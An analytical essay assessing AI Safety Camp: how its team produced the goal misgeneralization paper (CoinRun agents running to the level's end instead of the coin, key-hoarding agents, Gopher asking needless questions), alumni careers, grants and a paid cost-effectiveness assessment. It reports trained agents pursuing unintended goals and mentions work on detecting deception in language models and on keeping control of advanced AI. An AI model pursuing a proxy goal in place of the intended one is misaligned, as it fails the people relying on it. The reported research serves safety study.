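The goal misgeneralization paper began as a project at AISC5, a four-month online edition of the camp in 2021. A small team trained AI systems to play simple video games, then tested them on slightly changed versions. The systems kept their skills but often used them to pursue the wrong goal. The team had its main results by June 2021, and a revised version of the paper appeared at ICML in July 2022.

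### From the camp team to the conference

The organisers' report on the edition, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, describes six teams. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau worked on what they then called "objective robustness failures", with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator. Lee Sharkey was on a different team, which was trying to find out what individual neurons in a game-playing system respond to. Both teams ran experiments in the game CoinRun, and Sharkey became a co-author of the first team's work.

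jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, announced the results on LessWrong on 23 June 2021. ("jbkjr" appears to be Koch's username.) The post linked to a preprint and described the work as a collaboration between five people. An ICML workshop also accepted an early version, which the conference website lists as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and Sharkey. A year later, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the full paper at the main conference as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By then the list of authors had changed.

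| Person | Role at AISC5 | Named in the June 2021 post | Author of the ICML 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lauro Langosco | External collaborator | Yes | Yes, first author |
| Jack Koch | Team member | Yes | Yes |
| Lee Sharkey | Member of another team | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Pfau | Team member | Yes | Yes |
| James Le | Team member | Yes | No |
| David Krueger | None listed | No | Yes |

Krueger, a machine learning researcher, joined after the first preprint. The 2021 version used the word "goal" informally, for whatever a system seemed to be pursuing, and described a formal definition as beyond the scope of the project. The later version has a formal definition and the new name, goal misgeneralization.

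### Where the idea came from

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had already described the team's problem in 2019, warning that a trained system might pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Researchers often call this inner misalignment, to distinguish it from the more familiar problem of a badly chosen reward. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every speck of dust it picks up might learn to empty its bin on the floor and start again. The robot would score very well, and the fault would lie with whoever chose the points. In inner misalignment, the reward is right, but the system scores badly in a new situation because it is pursuing a different goal.

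Hubinger also tried to separate goals from skills in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. He called a system "capability robust" if, in new situations, it still does well at whatever goal its behaviour seems to serve. One reader objected that it was unclear what counts as doing "well".

Matthew Barnett had suggested an experiment using a game with keys and chests in 2019, and Hubinger had proposed one using a maze in 2020. The AISC5 team built both. According to jbkjr and Langosco, nobody had yet demonstrated such a failure in practice, and the ICML paper claims "the first explicit empirical demonstrations". The word "explicit" matters because the authors acknowledged that people who train such systems may well have known that this could happen, though they thought that few had discussed it as a separate problem.

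### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The game is part of Procgen, a collection of games in which a program generates new levels, so a system cannot succeed by memorising a few.

The team trained an agent (a system that chooses actions) by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. It was rewarded only for collecting the coin. The agent learned to play well over 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the far right.

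The team then tested the agent in levels where the coin had been moved to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles, though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident. It had apparently learned to reach the right-hand end, which had always earned the reward during training.

In the training levels, an agent pursuing the coin and one trying to reach the far right would have taken much the same route and earned the same reward. The researchers suspected that training favoured the goal of reaching the far right because it is simpler to act on, since the agent mostly has to keep moving right.

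To see how easily they could prevent the failure, they trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels, then tested each agent with the coin always in a random place. They counted a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin but reached the end. Failures of objective became less frequent as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased. Adam Shimi, whose AISC4 team had studied goal-directedness, pointed out in a comment that random coins in just 2 percent of training levels had cut these failures to about a third.

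This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in the reward. Suppose that an agent always reaches the end of the level, and that when the coin is in a random place it runs into it half the time. If the coin moves in 2 percent of levels, the agent's average reward is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99,

compared with 1 for an agent that always gets the coin. The "half the time" is an assumption, but the difference could never be more than 0.02.

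Shimi also noticed that capability failures became more common as the coin moved more often in training, so moving the coin was not a complete fix. He speculated that those agents might have learned that running right was not enough, but had not become good enough at the harder task.

The team also examined the agent's internal estimate of how much reward it could expect. During a test level, this estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than in response to the coin, though the team thought the coin might still have some effect. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier CoinRun analysis whose tools the team borrowed, had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end. But he pointed out that one part of the team's analysis used an agent trained on a slightly different version of the game, so more had changed than the position of the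 coin. That weakens the evidence about the agent's inner workings, but not the evidence about its behaviour.

### Keys, chests and the question of what the agent wants

In Barnett's game, the agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, for example, every key is worth a reward, so an agent that goes after keys does well. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, only three of the keys are useful.

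The trained agent nevertheless went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. The authors concluded that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests occasionally. Shimi suggested that the agent's goal was instead to collect all the keys first and then open all the chests, which also fits much of what the agent did.

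One of the maze experiments raises a similar problem. The team trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, which shows that it relied on colour more than shape. But the choice is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in the training had determined which of the two mattered.

The formal definition in the later version addresses part of this difficulty. It draws on an earlier method that compares two explanations of a system's path. Under the first, the system is an "agent" heading for some goal. Under the second, it is a "device" that follows fixed rules, such as always turning left at a wall. An evaluator calculates how probable the observed path would be under each explanation, averaging over many possible goals and many possible rules. Someone who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely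 can then work out

probability of "agent" = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device)).

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system acts as if it has a goal but earns little of the intended reward. The authors applied the method to artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. Some paths imitated a system that keeps heading for the old goal after the real one has moved. Others imitated a system that knows a single route and wanders at random until it comes across that route.

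This gives a clearer meaning to "acting as if it has a goal", but it depends on which goals and rules the evaluator includes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021 preprint) says that its experiments show that such failures exist and illustrate some causes, but do not prove that they will occur in the problems people care about. It also says that researchers might one day replace the distinction between goals and capabilities with a better one.

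### What others did with it

The clearest sign of influence is *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind that cites the camp team's work as a source of the idea and extends it beyond reinforcement learning. Under its stricter definition, a failure counts only if the system is capable of doing what its designers intended in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to learn the task.

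The CoinRun agent may not pass this test. It could run and jump, but nobody had shown that it could quickly learn to look for coins. Results from agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2 percent of levels suggest that it might, but those agents had trained on such levels from the start, so the results are not direct evidence.

Shah and colleagues added several new examples. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields. The researchers trained it in rounds of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested it in rounds of 200. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept gathering shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples. As in CoinRun, more varied training largely solved the problem. An agent trained in rounds of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained in rounds of 200.

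In another case, the researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of simple sums, each with two unknown numbers that the model had to ask the user for. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" It seemed to have learned to ask at least one question before answering.

The researchers had designed both of these tests themselves, but they also found a case of goal misgeneralization in a system that other people had built for a different purpose. Its designers had trained it to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that it could copy. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the system followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could see its own score. This partly answers the worry that goal misgeneralization only happens in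 games designed to produce it.

Other researchers reused the camp team's experiment to test possible solutions, which is arguably a better sign of its usefulness than a citation. A follow-up paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), trained a standard agent as the camp team had, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and compared it with a new method called ACE. The ACE agent continued to learn in levels with the coin in new places, but received no information about rewards there. According to the paper, it generalised to the correct goal.

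More recent evidence is weaker. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) cites the ICML paper four years after the camp, but a citation does not show that the newer work depends on it.

### How much credit should the camp get?

In the preprint's acknowledgements, the authors thank five camp organisers for bringing them together. They also list AI Safety Camp and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as funders, without saying how much each gave. One of the organisers, Max Chiswick, also helped adapt the code for training the agents. He had been on Sharkey's AISC5 team, and before that on an AISC4 team that studied how well AI systems generalise in automatically generated games. The camp therefore supplied some relevant experience as well as people, money and a deadline.

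The timing also supports the camp's claim. The June 2021 post already contained the CoinRun result, the effect of moving the coin, both mazes, and the keys and chests. Krueger's involvement and the formal definition came later, so the camp should get little direct credit for them. These additions may have helped the paper get into ICML, but the published versions don't show whether reviewers would have accepted it without them.

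The camp also shares the credit for the earlier stage. Barnett and Hubinger had suggested two of the environments, and Hubinger and Rohin Shah advised the team throughout the project. It is unclear whether the camp arranged this help or the team would have had it anyway. It is also unclear who proposed the topic. The camp deserves much more credit if the team settled on the idea together during AISC5 than if Langosco or Koch already planned to run these experiments, in which case the camp mainly gave them collaborators.

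It is unclear whether someone else would soon have done the same. The experiments were inexpensive, since each training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, or around $90 at an assumed $3 an hour. The team built on existing code and a public set of games, and anyone could read the proposals by Barnett and Hubinger. A motivated student could probably have done much of this work alone.

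But apparently nobody ran the experiments for about two years after Barnett's post. Shah commented in 2021 that he was glad someone had "finally" run them, which suggests that people in the field had been waiting for them. Cheap and obvious experiments can go undone for a long time if the people who think of them are busy with other things. A program that gives newcomers a few months and a team is well suited to running such experiments.

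The DeepMind paper came out in 2022, and the ICML paper had already listed it as forthcoming. If Shah and his colleagues would have written it anyway, the camp brought the first demonstrations forward by about a year. However, Shah had advised the camp team and knew its results from the start, so they may have prompted his project or changed its direction. In that case, the first demonstrations might have come even later without the camp, and the camp would deserve some credit for the DeepMind paper as well. A delay of six months to two years seems plausible, but this is a judgement based on these few dates, and none of the people involved appears to have given an estimate.

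## Where did alumni go to work, and what did they found?

The organisers credit the camp with 43 jobs in AI safety and 10 organisations that alumni founded. Their published list, from January 2025, contains 10 organisations but only 29 ordinary jobs. They do not appear to have published a newer count.

### The organisers' list

AI Safety Camp's appeal for AISC11 listed the number and kind of positions alumni had taken at each organisation. The entries add up as follows.

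| Kind of position | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 29 | Apollo Research (4), Conjecture (3), GovAI, Redwood, Timaeus and Pause AI (2 each), 14 others (1 each) |
| Internship | 7 | Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI and DeepMind (2 each), MIRI (1) |
| Scholar | 4 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| Contract | 1 | Anthropic |
| Founder | at least 16 | 10 organisations |
| Total | at least 57 | |

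No combination of these categories adds up to 43. All the categories except founders total 41, and jobs plus founders total 45. The organisers may have used a slightly different version of their records. Because of this small mismatch, donors can't tell whether the "43 jobs" include summer internships, or founders whose organisations are also counted in the other headline figure.

Each entry is a position, so someone who interned at DeepMind and later got a job there would appear twice. Linsefors, who both organised and took part in AISC1, could have two entries. According to AI Safety Camp's appeal for AISC10, she interned at MIRI and "initiated and spearheaded" AI Safety Support, and both organisations are on the list.

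The list also does not show how long anyone stayed. Seven of the positions were at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford University closed in 2024. A list of everyone's current jobs would be better evidence of whether the camp's alumni remain in the field.

The organisers wrote on the fundraising site Manifund that the camp "has led to" the jobs, and on LessWrong, citing the same figure, that alumni "went on to take" them. The list supports only the second wording, because it doesn't include what alumni were doing before the camp.

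### Ten organisations, three of them from camp conversations

The 10 organisations are AI Safety Support, AI Standards Lab, the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, Apollo Research, Arb Research, BlueDot, the Existential Risk Observatory, Leap Labs, Stop AI and one listed only as "AISAF". The organisers name only Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab as having started from conversations at the camp.

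The smaller number is better evidence that the camp works as an incubator. An alumnus who founds an organisation years later may have used something they learned at the camp, or might have founded it without attending. The organisers introduce the three names with "include", so there may be others, but they would presumably have mentioned Apollo if they thought it had started at the camp.

AI Standards Lab grew directly out of a camp team's project, and one of its members credited the camp with the lab's existence in a comment on an AI Safety Camp appeal on LessWrong. AI Safety Support has closer ties to the camp's organisers. JJ Hepburn took part in AISC3, helped to organise AISC4 and then joined Linsefors at AI Safety Support. Running the camp together may have mattered more for that partnership than any research project did.

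Arb Research, which the organisers list among the camp's successes, later assessed the camp and produced the main outside evidence about its effects.

The count leaves out groups that never become organisations, such as the "cyborgism" community, which explores ways for people and language models to do research together. Another commenter on LessWrong said that most of its founders had come out of the camp or done related projects there. That may have been a useful result.

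### Apollo Research

The list includes more ordinary jobs at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, than at any other organisation. The organisers count six alumni there, including both co-founders.

Lucius Bushnaq's path is the best documented of the six. At AISC6, in 2022, he and two teammates studied modularity, where a network splits into parts that work largely independently. They wanted to know why and when this happens in living things and in trained AI systems, since a system with separable parts should be easier to understand. The organisers' spreadsheet of outputs lists four posts from the team.

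In a comment on the AISC11 appeal, Bushnaq wrote that the project continued for two years after the camp, first with LTFF grants and then at Apollo. He has also said that Apollo's research on the inner workings of models is somewhat related to ideas he developed at the camp. This is stronger evidence than a job title, because the work continued as well as the career. The case is also unusual, since most camp projects end with the edition.

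The camp's effect on Apollo as a whole is harder to judge. The four employees may have found their jobs through people they met at the camp, or the founders may have hired them for their skills alone. If the camp's contacts led to the hiring, the six positions are partly one success that led to others. Six of the 29 jobs on the list, including the four at Apollo, are at organisations that alumni founded.

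Apollo may also stand out partly because the organisers, who had at first recorded only two alumni there, corrected the figure after Bushnaq told them about the others. One organiser replied that they still had to go through alumni's LinkedIn profiles. Other employers may have had nobody who checked the list and reported missing alumni.

### What share of participants found jobs?

The first eight editions had 251 participants, and *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives 159 for AISC9. AISC10 was only starting when the organisers published the list, so it makes sense to leave its participants out. That gives 410 participants and three possible rates:

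jobs only: 29 / 410 = 7.1 percent

jobs and founders: 45 / 410 = 11.0 percent

all positions: 57 / 410 = 13.9 percent

The organisers' headline figure of 43 jobs would give a rate of 10.5 percent. The middle figure is probably the most useful, since founding an AI safety organisation is a way of working in the field, while a summer internship may not lead to further work in it. But all these rates depend on who is missing from the list and who the organisers counted more than once.

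**Unknown positions** make the rates too low. The organisers say they list only the positions they know about, and that many more alumni work on AI safety in other ways, such as during a PhD or as independent researchers. Marcel Mir, for example, wrote in the comments that he was about to move to Brussels to work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which is not on the list. He had joined AISC9 after a master's degree in law and worked on a way for AI companies to disclose their training data under European rules. His team submitted its proposal to a consultation by the European Union's AI Office.

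Alumni with good news were also more likely to tell the organisers. Those who left the field had little reason to write in, but this does not distort the count of jobs, because they would not have added to it. The organisers therefore know much less about failures than about successes, and an outsider cannot assume that everyone missing from the list left the field.

**Repeat participants** also lower the rates. Kanad Chakrabarti wrote that he had done the camp for two years and was on his third. Karl von Wendt was a participant in 2022 and led a team in 2023. Each of them appears at least twice in the 410 but can appear only once in the count of jobs and founders. Assuming that one place in ten went to a returning participant, there would be 369 different people, and the rate for jobs and founders would be 12.2 percent.

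**Recent alumni** have had little time to find work. AISC9 ended about nine months before the organisers published the list, and some of its participants were still students. The appeal for AISC10, from about a year earlier, had a shorter list with 22 jobs and at least 13 founders at eight organisations. Only the first eight editions had finished by then:

earlier list: 22 / 251 = 8.8 percent

January 2025 list: 29 / 410 = 7.1 percent

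The number of jobs rose by almost a third, but the rate fell because the participant total now included AISC9, the largest edition so far. Even if AISC9 participants had taken all seven of the added jobs, only 4.4 percent of them would have had one. This does not show that AISC9 was worse than earlier editions, since a participant from 2018 had had more than six years to appear on the list.

Counting the later positions of people who were already in the field overstates the camp's effect. Chris Leong led an AISC10 project on using AI to give wise advice and continued it as a fellow at a research program. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025) describes him as "a long-time member of the AI Safety Community" who had run a fellowship in Sydney and completed several other programs. The project helped his research, by his own account, but the fellowship was not a new entrant's first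 position.

Nobody outside the organising team can correct for this, because the list does not have names, dates or previous jobs. It also doesn't show how many newcomers to the field would have entered it anyway. At least several dozen alumni seem to have worked in AI safety, and the true share of participants who have done so is probably higher than the share with known jobs.

### Career data since January 2025

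Later documents mention careers but give no counts. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* says that projects led to follow-up grants "and/or" helped team members move into full-time AI safety work, without saying how often either happened. One of the few specific awards went to a team that tested whether simple classifiers can detect deception inside a language model. The team received free computing time through a pilot scheme for such research.

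In the appeal for AISC12, Ellen again told donors that participants get jobs and start organisations. He linked to program outputs but gave no new total. AISC10 and AISC11 together ran about 60 projects, so the camp's career figures leave out a large share of its alumni. No published count would include a real participant who, like the invented web developer Ines, found a job in October 2025, six months after AISC10 ended.

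The organisers could fix much of this with little effort. They have participants' names, and many people list their jobs publicly, so they could look up everyone from AISC9 without waiting for alumni to write in.

### Where the $1.4 million in grants went

The organisers also tell donors that projects from the camp went on to receive $1.4 million in grants. The amounts in the AISC11 appeal add up to $1,378,000, so the rounded figure is accurate. Most of the money went to a few projects.

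| Project | Grants | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AISC8: policy proposals for high-risk AI | $594,000 | 43% |
| AISC7: why advanced AI may be inherently unsafe | $305,000 | 22% |
| AISC3: modelling cooperation | $240,000 | 17% |
| AISC6: modularity | $125,000 | 9% |
| Seven other projects | $114,000 | 8% |

The top two projects received 65 percent of the money, and the top four received 92 percent. Only 11 of the about 100 projects in the first nine editions appear. Half of those 11 received $30,000 or less, so the average of $125,000 per funded project is a poor guide to what a typical team could expect.

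The policy project became AI Standards Lab, and its funding fits well with the idea of the camp as an incubator. In the earlier appeal it had just $10,000. By January 2025 it had also received $184,000 from SFF and $200,000 each from Open Philanthropy and another fund. These grants account for about three quarters of the increase in the camp's total from $613,000 to $1,378,000. Ariel Gil, who works at the lab, argued that projects like his can start with volunteers and find funding more easily once they have something to show.

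The second-largest recipient, a project that Ellen leads with the researcher Anders Sandberg, is a weaker example. It aims to formalise the claim that people could not keep control of an AI system that can do most human work. The grants show that SFF thought this was worth funding, but not that the camp turned newcomers into researchers whom funders wanted to support. Without this project, the total would be $1,073,000, and the policy project would account for 55 percent of it.

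About two thirds of the money came from SFF and the LTFF, both of which have also funded the camp. AI safety has few funders, so some overlap is inevitable, but these grants are a less independent endorsement than the $400,000 the policy project raised from other large funders. Open Philanthropy, for example, had not funded the camp.

A grant also reflects what a funder expects from work the team has yet to do. Other researchers built on the experiments in the goal misgeneralization project's paper, but the project does not appear on the grants list. The list may be incomplete, since Bushnaq mentioned more than one LTFF grant and the organisers list only one for modularity. But a project can also influence other research without a grant, especially when its experiments cost little to run.

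The grants, jobs and organisations also overlap. AI Standards Lab accounts for at least two founders, one job, one organisation and $594,000 in grants, and the grants presumably pay for some of those positions. Bushnaq's research appears both as a grant and as a job at Apollo. Treating these figures as separate evidence would count the same few successes several times.

### Which jobs count as good?

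Even with a full and accurate list of alumni's jobs, people would disagree about the value of those jobs. The organisers call positions at OpenAI "net negative" and say they are "seriously concerned" about jobs at other companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the comments on the AISC11 appeal, Ellen noted that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and wrote that this "would be a reason not to donate to us".

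He argued that safety researchers can make a company's products easier to sell, or make its work look safer than it is, without solving the underlying problem. In his view, some alignment researchers at OpenAI had done this by developing shallow techniques that helped turn models into products. He was also unsure how much the camp had taught people to avoid making things worse.

Linsefors agreed that much of the AI safety community was too friendly with the leading companies, and she supported the camp's projects to pause AI development. But she also thought it was worth trying to solve alignment, and said that Ellen disagreed. The two ran the camp together, but they would therefore rate its technical projects differently.

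Some donors have the opposite worry. Austin Chen gave a small amount but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the polarisation he associated with campaigns to stop or pause AI. He thought he might even favour getting to advanced AI sooner. He could therefore count the two jobs at Pause AI and the founder of Stop AI against the camp.

So far these disagreements have little effect on the totals. OpenAI and DeepMind together account for two of the 29 jobs, and Pause AI accounts for another two. Excluding either pair would leave 27, or 6.6 percent of participants instead of 7.1. But a head count weights every job equally, and a donor who thinks that speeding up a leading AI company does serious harm might care more about one job at OpenAI than about several at small research groups.

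Campaigning could have a larger effect on future lists of alumni jobs. Ellen said the camp hosted about five stop or pause projects in each of 2024 and 2025, and AISC11 had 10, about a third of its projects. If many of those participants go on to work for campaign groups, donors may disagree much more about whether the camp is succeeding, even if they agree on the number of jobs. Reporting campaigning, research and company jobs separately would let donors judge for themselves.

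## What did the Arb Research assessment do, and what did it find?

This account relies on what the camp's organisers and other commenters wrote about Arb Research's assessment, not on Arb's own report. The main result they made public is that the camp creates one new AI safety researcher per $12,000 to $30,000 of funding, approximately. This range is based on proposed budgets and an estimated success rate, so it is more a projection for future camps than a record of what past ones cost.

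According to Manifund's page for the AISC10 appeal, the organisers commissioned Arb to survey and interview alumni. They also wanted to know whether in-person camps had more impact than online ones, to help them decide whether to bring the in-person format back. Ellen hoped the survey would give a fuller picture of bad experiences too.

In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) called the cost figure "one preliminary result". (Ellen posts under his first name.) In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq, the Apollo researcher, described Arb's work as mostly asking alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. Neither organiser said there how many alumni had answered, whom Arb counted as a researcher, or what the comparison between in-person and online camps had found.

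### Where the $12,000 to $30,000 comes from

The general formula is

cost per new researcher = spending / (participants × share who become researchers).

Linsefors gave the calculation in a comment, probably quoting Arb, since the text refers to "the organizers" in the third person. It starts from proposed spending of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumes roughly 100 participants a year, not counting research leads, of whom 5 to 10 percent become researchers. Combining the high and low values gives four estimates.

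| Estimate | Spending per year | Share who become researchers | New researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
| Middle 1 | $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
| Middle 2 | $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| Pessimistic | $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The organisers' post quoted only the two middle estimates, but the full range was $6,000 to $60,000. Leaving out the extremes makes sense if a cheap camp produces fewer researchers than an expensive one. That is plausible, because a larger budget pays for stipends and more support, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it. If the extra funding makes little difference to participants' careers, a $300,000 camp could easily end up with the pessimistic figure.

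Only the 5 to 10 percent figure could have come from what alumni actually did. It looks reasonable as the share of participants who entered the field, since the organisers' own list of jobs at the time gave 8.8 percent. Some of those people might have entered the field anyway, and Linsefors's comment does not show whether Arb allowed for that.

The estimates also depend on the assumed camp size of 100 participants a year. With 130 participants, the number given for AISC9, and the same spending and success rates, the middle estimates would fall to about $9,200 and $23,100. The calculation also gives 32 participants for AISC4, but AI Safety Camp's statistics show that the organisers accepted 32 people and only 24 took part. This error does not directly affect the estimates.

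### What the camp's budgets imply

The following illustration is not Arb's calculation. For AISC10, the organisers drew up a minimal budget of $58,000 and a normal one of $313,000. The minimal budget would have paid two organisers for four months to get the teams started, with no stipends or continuous support during the projects. The normal budget would have paid three organisers for six months and provided $185,000 in stipends for 40 leads and 125 team members. If both versions had 165 participants, the minimal one would cost about $350 per person and the normal one about $1,900.

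Dividing the cost per participant by the cost per researcher gives the share of participants who would have to become researchers:

minimal budget: 350 / 30,000 = 1.2 percent, up to 350 / 12,000 = 2.9 percent

normal budget: 1,900 / 30,000 = 6.3 percent, up to 1,900 / 12,000 = 15.8 percent

The minimal camp would therefore need to produce between two and five new researchers to fall within the quoted range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, and the normal camp would need to produce between 10 and 26. A donor can't tell from this range alone whether one participant in 80 becomes a researcher or one in six.

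AISC10's actual spending fell between the two budgets. Ellen later reported a total of $189,000, including $110,000 for organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. The edition began with 156 team members, so it cost about $1,210 per member. If 5 to 10 percent become researchers, the cost will be $12,100 to $24,200 per new researcher, which is within the quoted range. This supports the spending figures in the estimate, but the success rate still comes from earlier editions. The salaries may also include some back pay for AISC9, in which case AISC10 itself cost less than $189,000.

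### Costs that the figure leaves out

The camp's older accounts would make it look far cheaper. AI Safety Camp's statistics put the cost per participant at $67 for AISC6, $383 for AISC8 and $770 for AISC9, excluding organisers' salaries. With a success rate of 5 to 10 percent, AISC6 would have produced researchers for about $670 to $1,340 each, but that cost is low mainly because it leaves out those salaries. Arb's calculation avoids this problem to the extent that the proposed budgets paid organisers properly, though the minimal budget covered only four months.

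None of these figures includes the value of participants' time. At about 140 hours each, 100 participants spend 14,000 hours on the camp. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time is worth $280,000, and the first middle estimate becomes

($60,000 + $280,000) / 5 = $68,000 per new researcher.

A donor may reasonably ignore the time participants spend, because they choose to take part and many enjoy it. But that time is a loss to AI safety if they would otherwise have spent it learning about the field another way. Research leads, who are not included in the calculation's participant count, give up at least as many hours.

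Participants often continue training after the camp, too. Linsefors said that some go on to MATS, which she guessed costs around $50,000 per person, including stipends. MATS's funders pay most of the cost of training someone who attends both, but each program could count that person as a new researcher.

### Could Arb be independent?

Thomas Kwa, the alignment researcher who criticised the camp's publication record, objected that the organisers had commissioned the assessment. Arb was also assessing a program that had helped create it, and Ellen's list of alumni positions includes two of Arb's founders.

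Ellen replied that this was a valid concern and that he had worried about conflicts of interest. He and Linsefors had told Arb on an introductory call that they wanted neutral research. Gavin Leech of Arb then stepped back and appointed Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, as the main evaluator. However, Misha Yagudin, also of Arb, had taken part in early camps. Ellen thought all this was enough reason to take the report "with a grain of salt" and encouraged readers to look for unsound premises.

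Holton's appointment reduced the problem of personal ties, but the camp was still paying for the assessment. Oliver Habryka, who had recommended against an LTFF grant for a later edition of the camp, thought this mattered a lot. He expected that people would very rarely criticise their clients strongly in public, but said that a long record of neutral paid reports would change his mind about a particular evaluator.

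One of the organisers replied that this was a one-off job and that they were unlikely to pay Arb again whatever it found. Habryka thought this helped only a little. He argued that people feel indebted to those who have paid them, and that Arb would go on to deal with other clients.

Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence the result, but she accepted that outsiders could not know this. She also said she was reassured that the investigation had turned up nothing surprising so far. That is less reassuring for a donor, because an evaluator reluctant to criticise the camp would not have surprised her either.

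She also pointed to Filan's survey and Steiner's interviews as evaluations the camp had not commissioned. Neither estimates how many participants became researchers, so they cannot confirm Arb's figure. Bushnaq agreed that an independently commissioned report would be better evidence, but wondered who would have commissioned it.

The conflict of interest matters less for the cost figure than it would for a general verdict on the camp, because anyone can redo the calculation with different assumptions. Someone who suspects that the true success rate is half of Arb's can double the cost figure. But choosing a better rate would require knowing how many alumni Arb reached and how it decided who counted, and a friendly evaluator could most easily be generous on those points.

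### Is the number of researchers the right measure?

Kwa's second objection would apply even to a fully independent assessment. He argued that impact is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people account for most of it, so it would be better to measure the value of the research alumni produce than to count researchers.

For example, suppose two programs each spend $240,000. The first produces 12 researchers, who each do one unit of useful research during their careers. The second produces six, of whom five do one unit each and the sixth does 55. The first program looks twice as good by cost per researcher, at $20,000 compared with $40,000. But it pays $20,000 per unit of research, while the second pays $4,000.

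Linsefors agreed that this was important. She said that the camp had some very successful alumni, and that having none would count heavily against the program. She was less sure how successful they would have been without the camp. In the example, if the most productive researcher would have done the same work anyway, the second program's cost per unit rises from $4,000 to $48,000. Measuring research value instead of counting people makes the result depend even more on what one or two people would have done without the program.

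Another reason she gave for counting researchers was that it takes much less work than tracking down everything alumni have published since the camp. She guessed that the extra work was partly why Arb had not tracked those publications. Bushnaq, who defended the camp on most other points, agreed that the measure was "not great".

The choice between cost per participant and cost per new researcher matters most in comparisons with MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, an AISC6 participant who co-founded Apollo Research, guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. Another commenter, William Kiely, pointed out that if he meant cost per new researcher, MATS would be paying $600,000 to $1.5 million for each one. Linsefors thought Hobbhahn meant cost per participant. The camp cost $600 to $3,000 per participant, so MATS would cost $30,000 to $150,000, a range that includes her guess of $50,000.

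If that guess is right, MATS could not match the camp's quoted range, because each new researcher would cost $50,000 even if every participant became one because of the program. The camp would be cheaper per researcher however good MATS's researchers were. Hobbhahn thought MATS had more impact overall, and he supported the camp because it cost so little.

Someone who believes that only the most talented researchers matter might still prefer to fund MATS alone. Linsefors replied that this would also make sense only if MATS and similar programs never rejected anyone worth training, which she found very hard to believe. The camp has a lower bar for admission, so it can accept people whom selective programs overlook. She cited participants who later attend MATS as proof of this. Their later attendance shows that the camp sometimes finds capable people early, but some of them might have got into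 MATS without it.

Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, argued more modestly that even someone who put 80 percent on the view that only top talent matters, and 20 percent on the value of casting a wider net, should probably still support the camp because it costs so little. His main worry was that some of the campaigning projects at AISC9 could make people in AI safety look uninformed or careless. Ellen replied that he had carefully limited the scope of each project. A count of new researchers would miss any such harm, because a bad project never lowers the count.

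### The second report

Linsefors mostly let Arb decide how to do the evaluation, but she asked it to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how important the camp had been to them. She said in January 2024 that Arb would present the results in a second report. If impact is heavy-tailed, these alumni account for most of the value, so they are the right people to ask first. Their answers would still be estimates of how the camp affected them, and gratitude to the camp could bias those estimates.

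There is no clear evidence that the second report appeared. AI Safety Camp's January 2025 appeal for AISC11 does not mention it, and neither do Ellen's later updates to donors on Manifund. The appeal does not cite the first assessment either, although it calls the program "cost-efficient" and a price per researcher would have been an obvious number to include. Arb may never have finished the second report, or the organisers may have decided not to use it. These omissions are weak evidence either way and do not show that the interviews went badly for the camp.

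## How much would have happened without the camp?

On AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for AISC11, three alumni estimated how much sooner the camp brought them into full-time AI safety work. JJ Hepburn, who took part in AISC3, put it at 18 months or more. Ariel Gil guessed at least a year. Lucius Bushnaq thought that without the camp he would probably have found a job in the field a year or more later, and might never have found one.

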